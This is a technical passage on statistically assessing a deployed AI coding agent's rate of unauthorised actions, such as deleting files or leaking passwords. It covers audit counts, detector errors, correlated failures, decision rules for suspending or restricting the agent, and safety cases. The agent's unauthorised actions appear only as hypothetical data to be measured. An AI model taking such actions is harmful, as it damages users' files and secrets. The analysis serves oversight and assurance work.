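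The guarantee can become unhelpful when data and beliefs conflict. After the five failures in the actual audit, the reviewers would have to raise the claimed bound to about 0.0094 to have 95% confidence in it. The exact one-sided bound, which uses no prior beliefs, is 0.0021. The first bound is higher because the worst prior starts with all of the 80% at the floor, and the audit data have to outweigh it. Most people would instead take five failures as evidence that the 80% was misplaced.

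It often helps to ask the reviewers for one or two more beliefs before the audit. Suppose they also think there is only a 20% chance that the failure rate is below 0.00002, because they doubt the agent is nearly perfect. The guaranteed confidence after one failure then rises from 0.09 to 0.57. If they are instead 95% sure the rate is at most 0.0005, it rises to 0.77, and with both beliefs it reaches 0.89. Salako and Muhammad show that as such statements become more detailed, the worst case approaches the answer from a complete prior. The reviewers can stop before they have to invent beliefs.

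They should also check the 80%, because the confidence after a clean audit depends heavily on it. Deployment Simulation's record on GPT-5.4 would not justify it, since almost half of the actual rates were well above the forecast. If they allow for a twofold error, that record could justify 75% confidence that the rate is at most 0.0002. After a clean audit of 5,000 sessions, confidence in the claim would then be at least 0.93.

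## Correcting for task mix, linked failures and faulty detection

Every estimate so far starts from five failures in 5,000 sessions. That count is a guide to future use only if users keep bringing the same mix of tasks, one failure doesn't make another more likely, and the detector flags all the failures and nothing else. A mistake about any of these can change the estimate by more than the full range of the reviewers' disagreement about the prior. Widening the set of priors doesn't correct the mistake, because the analyst updates every prior with the same misleading count.

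### Weighting failure rates by task

An agent's failure rate depends on what its users ask it to do. Software engineers call the distribution of tasks that users actually give a system its operational profile. If task type j makes up a share w_j of sessions and fails at rate p_j, the overall failure rate is

$$p=\sum_j w_j\,p_j.$$

Suppose 4,000 of the audited sessions were code editing, with one failure, and 1,000 were server maintenance, with four. The observed failure rates are then 0.00025 for editing and 0.004 for maintenance. Suppose also that maintenance made up only 2% of the pre-release tests, compared with 20% of the audit. With the tests' task mix, these rates would give an overall rate of 0.000325. The difference in task mix therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between the released estimate and the audit.

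The split also changes how much weight the pre-release evidence carries. If only 2% of that evidence concerns maintenance, a strength of 1,000 to 20,000 sessions becomes 20 to 400 for maintenance and 980 to 19,600 for editing. If the reviewers keep their range of 0.00005 to 0.0002 for both types, the audit gives posterior means of 0.00008 to 0.00024 for editing and 0.0029 to 0.0039 for maintenance. The overall estimate then depends on the future mix of editing and maintenance sessions.

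| Maintenance share of future sessions | Range of estimates |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.00014 to 0.00031 |
| 20% | 0.00064 to 0.00098 |
| 40% | 0.0012 to 0.0017 |

Without the split, the audit gave 0.00024 to 0.00087. At a 20% share, the lower end rises to 0.00064 because even the most trusting reviewers' 20,000 sessions included few of the tasks that went wrong. These ranges cover only the disagreement between priors. The exact 95% interval for four failures in 1,000 sessions is 0.0011 to 0.010, so the uncertainty in the maintenance rate is much wider than the range of 0.0029 to 0.0039.

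The auditors should define the task types before they look at the failures. With only five failures, they could almost always find some grouping afterwards that makes one type look dangerous.

### HIP-LLM

Dividing an audit by task leaves few sessions of each type. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) propose HIP-LLM, a model that uses evidence about one type of task to inform the estimates for related types. It groups subdomains, such as basic Python problems, into domains, such as coding, which together make up the system.

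HIP-LLM works with success rates, but it is easy to rewrite in terms of failures. For each subdomain j in one domain,

$$k_j \sim \text{Binomial}(n_j,\,p_j),\qquad p_j \sim \text{Beta}\big(sy,\ s(1-y)\big),$$

$$y \sim \text{Beta}(b,\,a),\qquad s \sim \text{Gamma}(c,\ \text{rate } d).$$

All subdomains in the domain share the same unknown mean y and strength s. For given values of y and s, the estimate for subdomain j is (sy + k_j)/(s + n_j), the same weighted average as for a single beta prior. But the analyst infers y and s from all the subdomains together, so a failure in one kind of coding task raises the estimates for other coding tasks, especially those with few sessions. Statisticians call this partial pooling. HIP-LLM treats separate domains, such as coding and law, as independent, so failures in one don't change the estimate for the other. An analyst who doubts that they are independent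 can place both under a larger domain.

The assessor expresses expectations about y and s through four numbers, a, b, c and d, each given as an interval. In an example from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, an assessor expects a success rate of 0.8 to 0.9, with confidence worth 30 to 100 observations. They translate this into a from 8 to 18, b from 2 to 4, c from 3 to 10 and d = 0.1. The prior mean success rate is a/(a + b), so if a and b vary freely within their intervals, it can be as low as 8/12, or 0.67. An assessor who wants to exclude such values has to restrict which pairs of a and b are allowed.

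The analyst computes a posterior for many settings within the intervals, then uses usage weights to combine the subdomain rates into domain rates and the domain rates into a system rate. The weights can be fixed numbers or distributions, and the analyst can revise them without repeating any tests. For each possible rate, the analyst records the lowest and highest posterior probability, across these settings, that the true rate is below it. These bounds form two curves, which make up the posterior envelope. The experiments used 160 settings per domain. Since a finite sample can miss the most extreme settings, the computed envelope may be somewhat too narrow.

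### The chance of a run without failures

HIP-LLM defines reliability as the probability that the next m tasks all succeed. If the failure rate is p, this probability is (1 − p)^m, which the analyst averages over the posterior. For a beta posterior and rare failures, the average is approximately

$$\left(\frac{s+n}{s+n+m}\right)^{sy+k}.$$

After the coding agent has failed five times, the reviewers' set of priors gives a probability of 0.45 to 0.79 that its next 1,000 sessions will contain no failure. For 10,000 sessions, the range is 0.006 to 0.13. The range is widest at about 2,000 sessions and narrows for longer runs because a failure becomes likely under every prior.

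Using the posterior mean in place of p badly underestimates the probability of a long run without failures, because it ignores the chance that the true rate is well below its mean. For the most pessimistic prior, it gives a probability of 0.00017 for 10,000 sessions without a failure, about 35 times too low.

The formula also assumes that each task comes at random from the whole mix. At the rates observed in the audit, 500 sessions drawn from that mix have a 61% chance of containing no failure. The chance is 88% for a user who only edits code and 13% for one who only maintains servers. A developer who quoted 61% to all customers would be wrong about those who do only one kind of work.

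### What the experiments found

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 on two coding benchmarks and two reading benchmarks. They had no data on real use, so they set the usage weights in proportion to benchmark size, which they say is no substitute for a real operational profile.

GPT-4o answered 91% of questions correctly on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, but only 55% on RACE-H, a set of school reading exams. If the share of RACE-H questions rises from 10% to 90%, its success rate, weighted by each set's share of questions, falls from 0.87 to 0.59. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%, and the same change lowers its rate only from 0.89 to 0.85. One overall score would not show how much more GPT-4o's reliability depends on which questions its users ask.

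The results for whole systems are less dependable. GPT-4o's benchmark scores and the stated weights imply an overall success rate of about 0.68, the lowest of the four models. But the published reliability curves start at 0.80 or higher for every model and rank GPT-4o second.

The team compared HIP-LLM with other methods by simulating a system with a known success rate of 0.5860 and giving each method 1,900 results. One of the other methods, HiBayES, is an earlier hierarchical model with a single uniform prior.

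| Method | Error with weights from sample sizes | Error with true weights | Width of 90% interval with true weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate beta models, uniform priors | 0.0127 | 0.0078 | 0.058 |
| Separate beta models, priors centred on the truth | 0.0111 | 0.0064 | 0.050 |
| HiBayES | 0.0128 | 0.0110 | 0.055 |
| HIP-LLM | 0.0109 to 0.0147 | 0.0044 to 0.0122 | 0.065 |

In each column of errors, HIP-LLM's range contains the errors of all the other methods, so the comparison gives no reason to think HIP-LLM is more accurate, though it does show how much the estimate depends on the prior. All the errors are small compared with the methods' intervals, so the differences could be luck. HIP-LLM's published figures for the case with ten times as many results can't all be right. With the true weights, its medians run from 0.5784 to 0.5797 but its 90% interval starts at 0.5832, and a posterior's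 median can't lie outside its interval.

None of this tests HIP-LLM on rare failures. The models failed on between 9% and 58% of the questions in each benchmark, so even the smallest samples contained many failures. The priors suited those rates too, since the intervals for a and b ran from 1 to 12, which puts the average prior failure rate between 8% and 92%. An analyst studying the coding agent would need very different intervals.

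When there are few failures, the estimates depend heavily on the interval chosen for the strength s. If editing and maintenance share a mean of 0.001, a strength of 100 gives estimates of 0.0037 for maintenance and 0.00027 for editing, while a strength of 10,000 gives 0.0013 and 0.0008. The audit's counts are only about 1.7 times as probable with the higher strength as with the lower, which is too small a difference to settle how alike the two tasks are. The assessor has to judge that from what the tasks involve.

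HIP-LLM also assumes that tasks succeed or fail independently once their rates are known. To make this plausible, the team cleared the model's context between tasks and excluded agents whose memory or tools link one task to the next. They also ran 300 BoolQ questions in one continuous conversation, which accumulated about 200 kilobytes of context. To represent the effect of memory, they then raised the assumed success rate on BoolQ from 0.915 to 0.940 and 0.945, and the envelopes shifted smoothly. This shows what happens if memory makes a model slightly better, but not how much wider the envelopes should be when one failure leads to others, which is the main worry with a coding agent.

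### Failures with a common cause

Suppose the 5,000 audited sessions came from 250 users with 20 sessions each, and all five failures happened to one user, whose faulty script kept sending the agent to the wrong folder. Because the failures share a cause, the auditors have seen one incident rather than five. If sessions failed independently, the chance that all five failures would happen to the same user would be about 1 in 6.7 billion.

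Counting it as one failure in 5,000 sessions returns the reviewers' estimates to the one-failure range of 0.00008 to 0.0002, which includes the released estimate of 0.0001, so the two no longer conflict. However, the range now describes the rate of incidents, while the released estimate describes the rate of failed sessions. If future incidents also spoil five sessions each, the rate of failed sessions is 0.0004 to 0.001, and a developer who cares about the number of deleted files should use these higher figures. The developer should also recount the pre-release failures by incident, since two failures in one broken test environment would be a single incident.

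Another correction keeps the observed rate and reduces its weight. Survey statisticians do this with an effective sample size. If sessions come in groups of g, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two sessions in the same group, then

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(g-1)\rho}.$$

When all five failures occur in one user's 20 sessions, the estimated correlation is 0.21 and the effective sample size is about 1,000. The audit then counts as one failure in 1,000 sessions instead of five in 5,000, and the reviewers' range becomes 0.0001 to 0.0006. The upper end is three times as high as when the auditors count one failure in 5,000 sessions. Which correction to use depends on whether the auditors want to estimate the rate of incidents or of failed sessions.

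Using an effective sample size corrects the overconfidence that comes from treating linked sessions as separate evidence. Frequentist methods include a similar correction. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe a report for Anthropic in which Miller widens the error bars on benchmark scores when questions are related. Applied to the audit, that adjustment raises the standard error of the rate from 0.00045 to 0.001, which is as large as the rate itself.

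The correction can be no more accurate than the estimate of ρ, which here depends on a single user. A clean audit provides no estimate of ρ because it contains no failures to compare. If the reviewers assume a correlation of 0.21 anyway, 5,000 clean sessions again count as about 1,000, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.0006 to 0.003. Adding sessions from the same users helps less and less, because at this correlation each user can count for at most 1/ρ, or about five, independent sessions.

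Adjusting the effective sample size cannot supply evidence about situations the audit never covered. If all 5,000 sessions used the same version of the agent during a quiet month, differences between users are not evidence about the next version or a busier month. Salako and Zhao conclude that if the assessor has any doubt about independence, a long failure-free record eventually lowers the guaranteed confidence. Salako and Muhammad reach the same conclusion for a vehicle's safety monitor.

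For an agent that remembers past sessions, it may be simplest to count users instead of sessions. If one user in 250 is affected, the exact 95% interval for the share of users affected is 0.0001 to 0.022. The interval is very wide, but it requires only that users are independent of each other, which a developer can check more easily than the independence of sessions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest a more ambitious approach for HIP-LLM, in which the unit is a whole interaction and a hidden state carries over from one interaction to the next.

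### Flags and failures

An audit counts the sessions that a detector flags, which may not be the sessions that failed. Let f₊ be the probability that the detector flags a session without a failure, and f₋ the probability that it misses a failure. The flagged rate q and the true rate p are related by

$$q=(1-f_-)\,p+f_+\,(1-p),\qquad p=\frac{q-f_+}{1-f_+-f_-}.$$

A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.001 would produce five flags in 5,000 sessions on average, even if the agent never failed. If the true failure rate were the developer's released estimate of 0.0001, about 64% of audits would produce five or more flags. Five flags are about 4.5 times as probable at a true rate of 0.0001 as at 0.001, so the audit is now slight evidence for the developer's estimate. If the analyst updates the reviewers' set using a model of this detector, and assumes it misses no failures, the resulting range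 is 0.00002 to 0.0002, which no longer conflicts with that estimate.

The formula for p needs an accurate value of f₊. If f₊ were 0.002, the formula would give a failure rate of −0.001. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) points out that estimating the flagged rate first and then converting it can give impossible probabilities like this. Updating the true rate directly, as in the range above, avoids them but still requires a value for f₊. Showing that f₊ is below 0.0001 would take about 30,000 sessions known to be clean, none of them flagged.

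Someone can read the five flagged sessions. If careful reading confirms that all five are failures, the false-positive rate no longer matters. This works well for rare failures because there are few flags to read.

Missed failures are harder to correct for because they could be anywhere among the other 4,995 sessions. If the five flags are real but the detector misses half of all failures, the implied failure rate doubles to 0.002. Entering ten failures in 5,000 sessions would overstate the evidence, because only five were observed. When failures are rare, the correct calculation is close to treating the audit as five failures in 2,500 sessions. The reviewers' range is then 0.00027 to 0.0015, compared with 0.00044 to 0.0017 for ten failures in 5,000.

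Auditors learn little about the miss rate from reading a sample of unflagged sessions. If they read 300 and find no failures, there could still be about 50 missed failures in the rest. Planting known failures and counting how many the detector catches is more efficient. If it catches 10 out of 20, the exact 95% interval for its miss rate is 0.27 to 0.73, and the implied failure rate is between 0.0014 and 0.0037. Planted failures may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the true miss rate could be higher. If the pre-release tests used the same detector, the reviewers also need to correct the prior mean.

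### When detector error prevents learning

Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model allows every prior mean. With s = 2 and a perfect detector, five failures in 5,000 sessions give a probability of 0.0010 to 0.0014 that the next session fails. But Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani (2005), in *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance*, proved that if the detector has any chance of making either kind of error, the range is 0 to 1, no matter how many sessions the auditors examine.

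The cause is a group of extreme priors. Consider a prior that is almost certain that every session contains a failure. With a perfect detector, a single clean session rules this out. With a detector that misses half of all failures, the 4,995 clean reports could all be mistakes. That is absurdly improbable, but it isn't impossible. If the prior leaves a probability ε for ordinary failure rates, the posterior odds in favour of ordinary rates are

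$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{P(\text{audit}\mid\text{ordinary rates})}{P(\text{audit}\mid\text{every session fails})}.$$

If the five flags are real, the second fraction is at most about 10^1,488 for this audit. Because this number is finite, a small enough ε outweighs it, and Walley's model contains priors with such an ε because it includes prior means arbitrarily close to 1. A longer audit increases the second fraction, but the model always contains a prior extreme enough to cancel the increase. At the other end of the set, under a prior that makes it almost certain that the agent never fails, every flag can be explained as a false positive.

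Piatti and colleagues illustrate the jump with two observations of the same category and s = 2. The probability that the next outcome belongs to that category is between 0.5 and 1 if observation is perfect, but between 0 and 1 with any error rate above zero. Their other example has 12 observations of one category and 23 of another, each with a 20% chance of being wrong. When they plot the estimate for the first category against its prior mean, it appears to peak at about 0.34. The curve actually climbs to 1, but this is visible only in a close-up of prior means above 0.99999.

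They also prove that the upper probability of a failure falls below 1 only if the auditors observe something that can't happen in a failed session, and that the lower probability rises above 0 only if the auditors observe something that can't happen in a clean one. Confirming the five flags by hand rules out false alarms, so it brings the lower probability back above 0. If the detector misses half of all failures, the lower probability becomes about 0.002, but the upper probability stays at 1.

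In 2009, Piatti and colleagues extended the result to other near-ignorance sets of priors, including for observations that are measurements instead of categories. Predicting the next flag instead of the next failure doesn't help if the model includes the errors, because the range then covers every flag rate possible with that detector. Most people who use Walley's model ignore errors of observation. Piatti and colleagues consider this hard to justify but admit that it has often produced useful results, and they call this contradiction an open problem.

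For a rare failure, the two ends of the range should be treated differently, because an upper probability of 1 comes entirely from priors that nobody holds. Suppose the reviewers confirm the flags. With s = 2 and a 50% miss rate, excluding every prior mean above 0.999999, which is still an implausibly high failure rate, shrinks the range from 0.002–1 to 0.002–0.0028. Piatti and colleagues report the same effect in "preliminary experimental analyses", but worry that any such limit is arbitrary. The limit is easy to defend for the coding agent, because users would have noticed if it deleted files in nearly every session. Cattaneo's cut-off would also remove these priors, because they predicted the audit so badly.

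A lower probability of 0 is more reasonable. A false-positive rate of 0.001 can explain the five unread flags without any failures, and this doesn't require an extreme prior. Only confirming the flags or finding a detector with far fewer false positives would justify raising the lower probability.

The reviewers' set doesn't have this problem because it limits the prior mean to 0.0002 and the prior strength to 20,000 sessions. Anyone using a near-ignorant set with an automated detector should first check whether the answer still makes sense when the detector's error rate is slightly above zero.

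### Logs that omit the type of failure

A log can contain the correct number of failures without recording their types. Salako and Muhammad study this problem with conservative Bayesian inference, using the example of a monitor that decides whether to interrupt a self-driving vehicle. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by missing a danger, and some logs record only that it failed.

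If the two types have rates P and Q, and the log contains k₁ failures of the first type and k₂ of the second, the probability of the record is proportional to

$$P^{k_1}Q^{k_2}(1-P-Q)^{n-k_1-k_2}.$$

Without the types, it is proportional to

$$(P+Q)^{k}(1-P-Q)^{n-k}.$$

The two expressions are the same when there are no failures, so a clean record gives the same guaranteed confidence with or without types. After one failure, the expressions can lead to very different conclusions.

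Suppose the coding agent's two types of failure are deleting a file and leaking a password. As before, the reviewers are 80% sure that the total failure rate is at most 0.0001, with a floor of 0.000001, and want to claim that it is at most 0.0005. The audit finds one failure in 5,000 sessions.

| What the log and the beliefs contain | Guaranteed confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| Type not recorded | 0.09 |
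| Recorded as a deletion, each type has a rate of at least 0.0000005 | 0.03 |
| Recorded as a deletion, no minimum for each type | 0 |

In the last row, the reviewers' beliefs allow for an agent that meets its goal and never deletes a file, because password leaks could account for its whole minimum failure rate. The worst prior puts the full 80% probability on agents like this. A single deletion rules them all out, so the guaranteed confidence falls to zero and stays there. The same happens after any failure when the total failure rate has no minimum. Setting a separate minimum for each type of failure prevents this.

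Salako and Muhammad find much larger differences at the reliability they want for vehicles. Their assessor is 90% sure that the monitor fails at most about once in 9 billion decisions. If a failure occurs after roughly 900 billion correct decisions, regaining 95% confidence takes about 10 trillion more when the log records the type and each type has a minimum rate. That is about a thousand times the number required when the log omits the type. The method is cautious, but it guarantees the worst case only for the evidence that goes into it, so an assessor who uses the less detailed log may overestimate how cautious the analysis is.

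To use a log without types safely, the assessor should calculate the guaranteed confidence for every possible assignment of types to the failures and report the lowest. For any one prior, the confidence from the untyped record is a weighted average of the confidences from these assignments, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. With two failures and two types, there are three assignments to check.

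One weakness of this remedy is that the result depends on how finely the reviewers divide the failures. If the coding agent's reviewers split the same minimum rate equally among nine types, the guaranteed confidence after one failure falls from 0.03 to about 0.007. With more types it would fall further, even though the agent and the audit are unchanged. Walley designed his model to avoid this dependence on categories. Types are worth separating when the reviewers have evidence about each one, and they should settle the list before the audit.

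The types themselves may be uncertain. A monitor's intervention changes what happens next, so a safe outcome doesn't show that the intervention was necessary. Salako and Muhammad describe using data recorded before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it. A coding agent's permission system creates the same difficulty. If it blocks a deletion, auditors have to decide whether the deletion would have been unauthorised, perhaps by replaying the session in a copy of the user's files. Salako and Muhammad's theorems assume the types are correct, so they don't cover a log that both omits some types and gets others wrong.

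## Reporting the range and deciding with it

After five failures in 5,000 sessions, the reviewers' priors give best estimates of the failure rate from 0.00024 to 0.00087. This range shows only how far the best estimates differ, and the true rate could easily lie outside it. Readers could misread the range if it were published alone, because most expect a range to contain the true value with high probability.

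### What to report

| Item | Entry for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Evidence | 5 confirmed unauthorised actions in 5,000 sessions, with the definition, the detector and the mix of tasks |
| Prior means | 0.00005 to 0.0002, the reviewers' own best estimates |
| Prior strengths | 1,000 to 20,000 sessions, because the reviewers disagree about how closely the tests resembled real use |
| Range of posterior means | 0.00024 to 0.00087 |
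| Union of the 95% intervals | 0.00009 to 0.0018 |
| Exact 95% interval from the audit alone | 0.0003 to 0.0023 |
| Probability of five or more failures under the priors | 0.0003 to 0.067 |

The union runs from the lowest limit of any prior's 95% interval to the highest. It has a probability of at least 95% under every prior in the set, so it is the safer range to quote to someone who will read only one. The report should also name the prior behind each end of the range of means (y = 0.00005 with s = 20,000 for the lower end, y = 0.0002 with s = 1,000 for the upper), so readers can judge which is more credible.

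Most readers will find consequences easier to use than rates. Over the next million sessions, the range of means implies 240 to 870 expected failures, and the union of intervals gives a range of about 90 to 1,800 for the actual number. For a customer who plans 1,000 sessions with the usual mix of tasks, the chance of at least one failure is between 21% and 55%.

The chance of avoiding failure depends on the number of future uses as well as the failure rate. In Salako and Muhammad's example of 4,602 uses without a failure, the chance of no failure is 99% over the next 46 uses, 90% over the next 500, and 82% over the next 1,000.

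The wording can also influence the decision. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, recommend telling executives the chance that a harm will happen, because stating the chance that it won't may encourage them to take more risk. They would therefore prefer "a 21% to 55% chance of a failure" to "a 45% to 79% chance of no failure", and would show it graphically, next to ratings of the evidence and the argument.

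### Three rules for choosing

Suppose the developer tolerates a failure rate of up to 0.0005, meaning that it considers suspending the agent as bad as 500 failures per million sessions. This limit lies inside the range of means, so some reviewers' estimates favour continuing and others favour suspension. The developer could also warn users, which it considers as bad as 100 failures per million sessions and which would prevent a tenth of failures. Or it could require users' approval for risky actions, which it considers as bad as 200 failures per million sessions and which would prevent half of failures.

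| Option | Expected cost per million sessions, in failures |
|---|---|
| Continue unchanged | 240 to 867 |
| Warn users | 316 to 880 |
| Require approval | 320 to 633 |
| Suspend the agent | 500 |

*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several rules for such cases. One of them, Γ-maximin, judges each option by its worst expected result over the set of priors. Here it chooses suspension, whose worst expected loss, equivalent to 500 failures, is the lowest of the four options. If the most optimistic reviewer is right, the developer has then accepted that loss to avoid 240 failures. Suspension also ends the deployed sessions that could have shown which reviewer was right.

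Γ-maximin almost always selects an option, even for someone who knows nothing, and that option may not be the best under any prior in the set. Troffaes gives an example with six bets on a coin whose probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.7. Γ-maximin selects a guaranteed payment of 2.35, although at every probability in that range some other bet has a higher expected payment.

Interval dominance removes an option only if its lowest expected cost is above the highest expected cost of another. In the table, no option's lowest cost is above 500, so all four remain. The advantage of the rule is that anyone can apply it to the published ranges without knowing the priors. The disadvantage is that it compares one option's cost under one prior with another option's cost under a different prior. It therefore keeps the warning, even though continuing unchanged is cheaper than the warning under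 every prior in the set. (The warning would be cheaper only if the failure rate were above 0.001.)

The third rule, E-admissibility, keeps every option that is best under at least one prior. Continuing is best for estimates below 0.0004, requiring approval is best between 0.0004 and 0.0006, and suspending is best above 0.0006. The warning is never best, so the rule drops it and keeps the other three. Applying the rule requires the whole set of priors, and the developer still has to choose among the remaining options.

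How often a set of probabilities leaves a decision open depends on the problem. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) applied interval dominance to language models answering multiple-choice questions. The team fine-tuned several variants of each model and let the model commit to an answer only if the lowest probability any variant gave that answer was above the highest probability any variant gave any other answer. The models committed on 73% to 91% of questions and were right on 89% to 98% of those. When the team corrupted the background text, the commitment rate fell from 87–92% to 65–71%, as desired.

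Indecision does little harm in a quiz, where the model can show the user the remaining answers. A deployed agent keeps running while its developer is undecided, so not choosing has the same effect as continuing unchanged. The developer should therefore decide in advance what to do when several options remain. Requiring approval is a reasonable choice here because, for any estimate in the range, it costs at most 133 more than the best option, while continuing can cost up to 367 more and suspension up to 260 more. It also lets the developer keep collecting evidence, provided the auditors still count the actions that users refuse to approve.

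### What would settle the matter

The developer can calculate how much more evidence would move the whole range to one side of the limit. Write L for the tolerated rate, with k and n now counting all failures and sessions since release. When L is above every prior mean, as it is here, the highest posterior mean is at or below L once

$$k\le Ln+\underline{s}\,(L-\overline{y}),$$

and the lowest is at or above L once

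$$k\ge Ln+\overline{s}\,(L-\underline{y}).$$

For the coding agent, these conditions are k ≤ 0.0005n + 0.3 and k ≥ 0.0005n + 9, where k is the number of failures and n is the number of sessions. On a graph of failures against sessions, their boundaries are parallel lines 8.7 failures apart, and the decision stays open while the observed number of failures is between them.

Reaching the first line requires 4,400 more sessions without a failure, and each failure adds another 2,000 sessions to that requirement. Across the reviewers' priors, the chance of no failures in the next 4,400 sessions is between 6% and 38%, and the expected number of failures is between one and four. If failures continue at a steady rate of 0.001 per session, the record reaches the second line at 18,000 total sessions, 13,000 more than the audit covered.

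If the true rate is exactly 0.0005, the record does not tend towards either line, and reaching one takes roughly 30,000 further sessions on average. A true rate just above the limit is also hard to detect. At 0.0006, the record would reach the lower line first about 40% of the time, compared with only about 3% at 0.001.

The lower line is a weak standard for a safety claim. After 4,400 clean sessions, the observed rate would be 0.00053, still above the limit, and the most pessimistic prior would give a 44% chance that the true rate is also above it. The developer would need about 12,900 further clean sessions, almost three times as many, for every prior to give at least 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.0005. This stricter standard suits a regulator who wants assurance, while the lower line is enough for someone who minimises expected cost.

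Both calculations assume that the developer keeps the whole record. If it fixed the fault behind the five failures and restarted the count from zero, the range would return to 0.00005 to 0.0002, entirely below the limit, and the agent would pass before completing a new session. Littlewood and Wright showed that keeping old failures in the record after a fix is the more cautious choice, and doing so matters even more when the prior is optimistic.

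Limiting exposure can make a wide range tolerable. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this works for aircraft. An aircraft type may make 100 million to a billion flights in its lifetime, but flight tests before certification might provide only about 1,000. The tests and other assurance need to support confidence only in the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. A failure-free record from that period then supports confidence in the next, when the fleet is larger. The coding agent has already failed, so it has no failure-free record to build on, but the developer can still cap its sessions. With a cap of 2,000 sessions until the next review, the expected number of failures is between 0.5 and 1.7.

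### Departing from the plan that was best beforehand

With a single prior, choosing the best plan before an audit for how to act on each possible result leads to the same decisions as waiting for the result and then picking the best option. Augustin (2003), in *On the Suboptimality of the Generalized Bayes Rule and Robust Bayesian Procedures*, shows that the two approaches can differ when options are judged by their worst case over a set of priors. His simplest example starts from complete ignorance. Updating doesn't reduce that ignorance, so a person who waits chooses the same option whatever the data show, while the best plan usually uses the data.

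The reviewers' set has the same problem. Suppose the only options are to continue or to suspend, with the losses given above. Before the audit, the plan with the lowest worst-case loss is to suspend after nine or more failures. The prior that determines this plan has y = 0.0002 and s = 20,000, and gives an expected loss of 200 failures per million later sessions. If the reviewers instead update on the audit result before applying Γ-maximin, they suspend after three or more failures. The audit found five, so the reviewers would continue under the original plan but suspend if they updated first.

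The reversal happens because the worst prior changes. The plan is evaluated against one prior for all possible results, but after five failures the highest estimate comes from the prior with a strength of only 1,000. Before the audit, suspending after three failures has a worst-case loss of 220, compared with 200 for continuing without an audit. A developer that follows Γ-maximin would therefore refuse a free audit if it expected to update afterwards.

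This is a defect, but it isn't obvious that the reviewers should stick to the plan. Under the weak prior with the same mean, waiting for nine failures instead of stopping at three raises the expected loss by about 30 per million, so the plan protects one reviewer but leaves another worse off. Augustin finds sound arguments for both standpoints and leaves the choice open. Troffaes notes that Seidenfeld has used sequential problems of this kind to argue against Γ-maximin. E-admissibility doesn't force a reversal, because each prior's best plan agrees with its best choice after updating. Whichever standpoint they take, the reviewers can compute and publish the threshold before the audit.

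### When every result widens the range

Updating can widen a range whatever the data turn out to be, an effect called dilation. Martin illustrates it with a fair coin and a fight between a boxer and a wrestler. Nobody knows who is likely to win or whether the fight is connected to the coin. The probability of heads starts at exactly 0.5. Then someone reports that either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the boxer lost. Under the generalised Bayes rule, the probability of heads could now be anywhere between 0 and 1. The opposite report would produce the same range.

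A short audit also dilates the reviewers' range. If 1,000 sessions produce no failures, the width of the range of means grows from 0.00015 to about 0.00017. One failure widens it to 0.0005, and more failures widen it further. The reviewers therefore know before they start that an audit of this length will leave their estimates further apart.

Critics see this widening as a sign that the rule is flawed, since evidence ought to help at least sometimes. But in this case the range widens because the reviewers already disagreed about how much weight to give the tests, and that disagreement affects their estimates only once there are new data to weigh against the tests. An audit of 5,000 sessions with one failure narrows the range, so whether the range widens depends on the length of the audit.

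Martin replies that people's intuitions come from precise probability, which behaves well only because it makes strong assumptions. Other updating rules also give odd results. Dempster's rule, an alternative for sets of this kind, leaves the coin's probability at 0.5 but also gives the boxer a chance of exactly 0.5 of winning, although nobody has any evidence about the fight. *Let's Be Imprecise in Order to Be Precise* (Gong and Meng, 2021) accepts that sets permit several ways to update and calls the incomplete ordering behind this "a feature, not a bug". It also welcomes a proposed compromise between Dempster's rule and a more pessimistic one, though the compromise gives up coherence.

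### Using a wide range to delay

A developer that wants to keep the agent running has an incentive to keep the range wide. Under interval dominance or E-admissibility, continuing stays on the list as long as some prior favours it, and adding a prior can only lengthen the list. If the panel adds a reviewer who expects a failure rate of 0.00005 and counts the tests as 100,000 sessions, the upper line moves from 9 to 45 failures above 0.0005n. At a steady failure rate of 0.001, completing the case for suspension would then take 90,000 sessions instead of 18,000.

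Γ-maximin removes this incentive, because the new optimistic prior doesn't change the worst-case expected loss from continuing. But it gives a competitor or hostile reviewer the opposite incentive, since adding a very pessimistic prior could force a suspension. A single prior doesn't prevent manipulation either, since whoever picks it can pick the result, and readers won't see the alternatives.

The best protection is to fix the set of priors, the decision rule and a deadline before the audit, as well as what happens if the limit is still inside the range at the deadline. For a harmful failure, the default should be a restricted mode, such as requiring approval. This gives the developer a reason to gather evidence quickly, since delay prolongs the restriction.

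### Probability claims in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Barrett and colleagues distinguish a probability stated in the claim from confidence in the claim. They compare the two to a weather forecast and the forecaster's record of being right. For the coding agent, the claim might be that the failure rate is at most 0.0005. After the audit, confidence in that claim ranges from 0.16 to 0.99 across the reviewers' priors. Doubts about the detector, the mix of tasks or the independence of sessions would add to this uncertainty.

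Barrett and colleagues used a small part of a safety case about cyber misuse to test two ways of combining confidence. The claim is that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days. It has seven components: monitoring, revising the safety case, shutting the system down, and the assumptions supporting each. With illustrative confidences between 0.6 and 0.9, multiplying the seven gives about 0.17. Adding the seven doubts gives more than 1, so the guaranteed confidence is zero. Either method would require about 99.3% confidence in each component to reach 95% overall.

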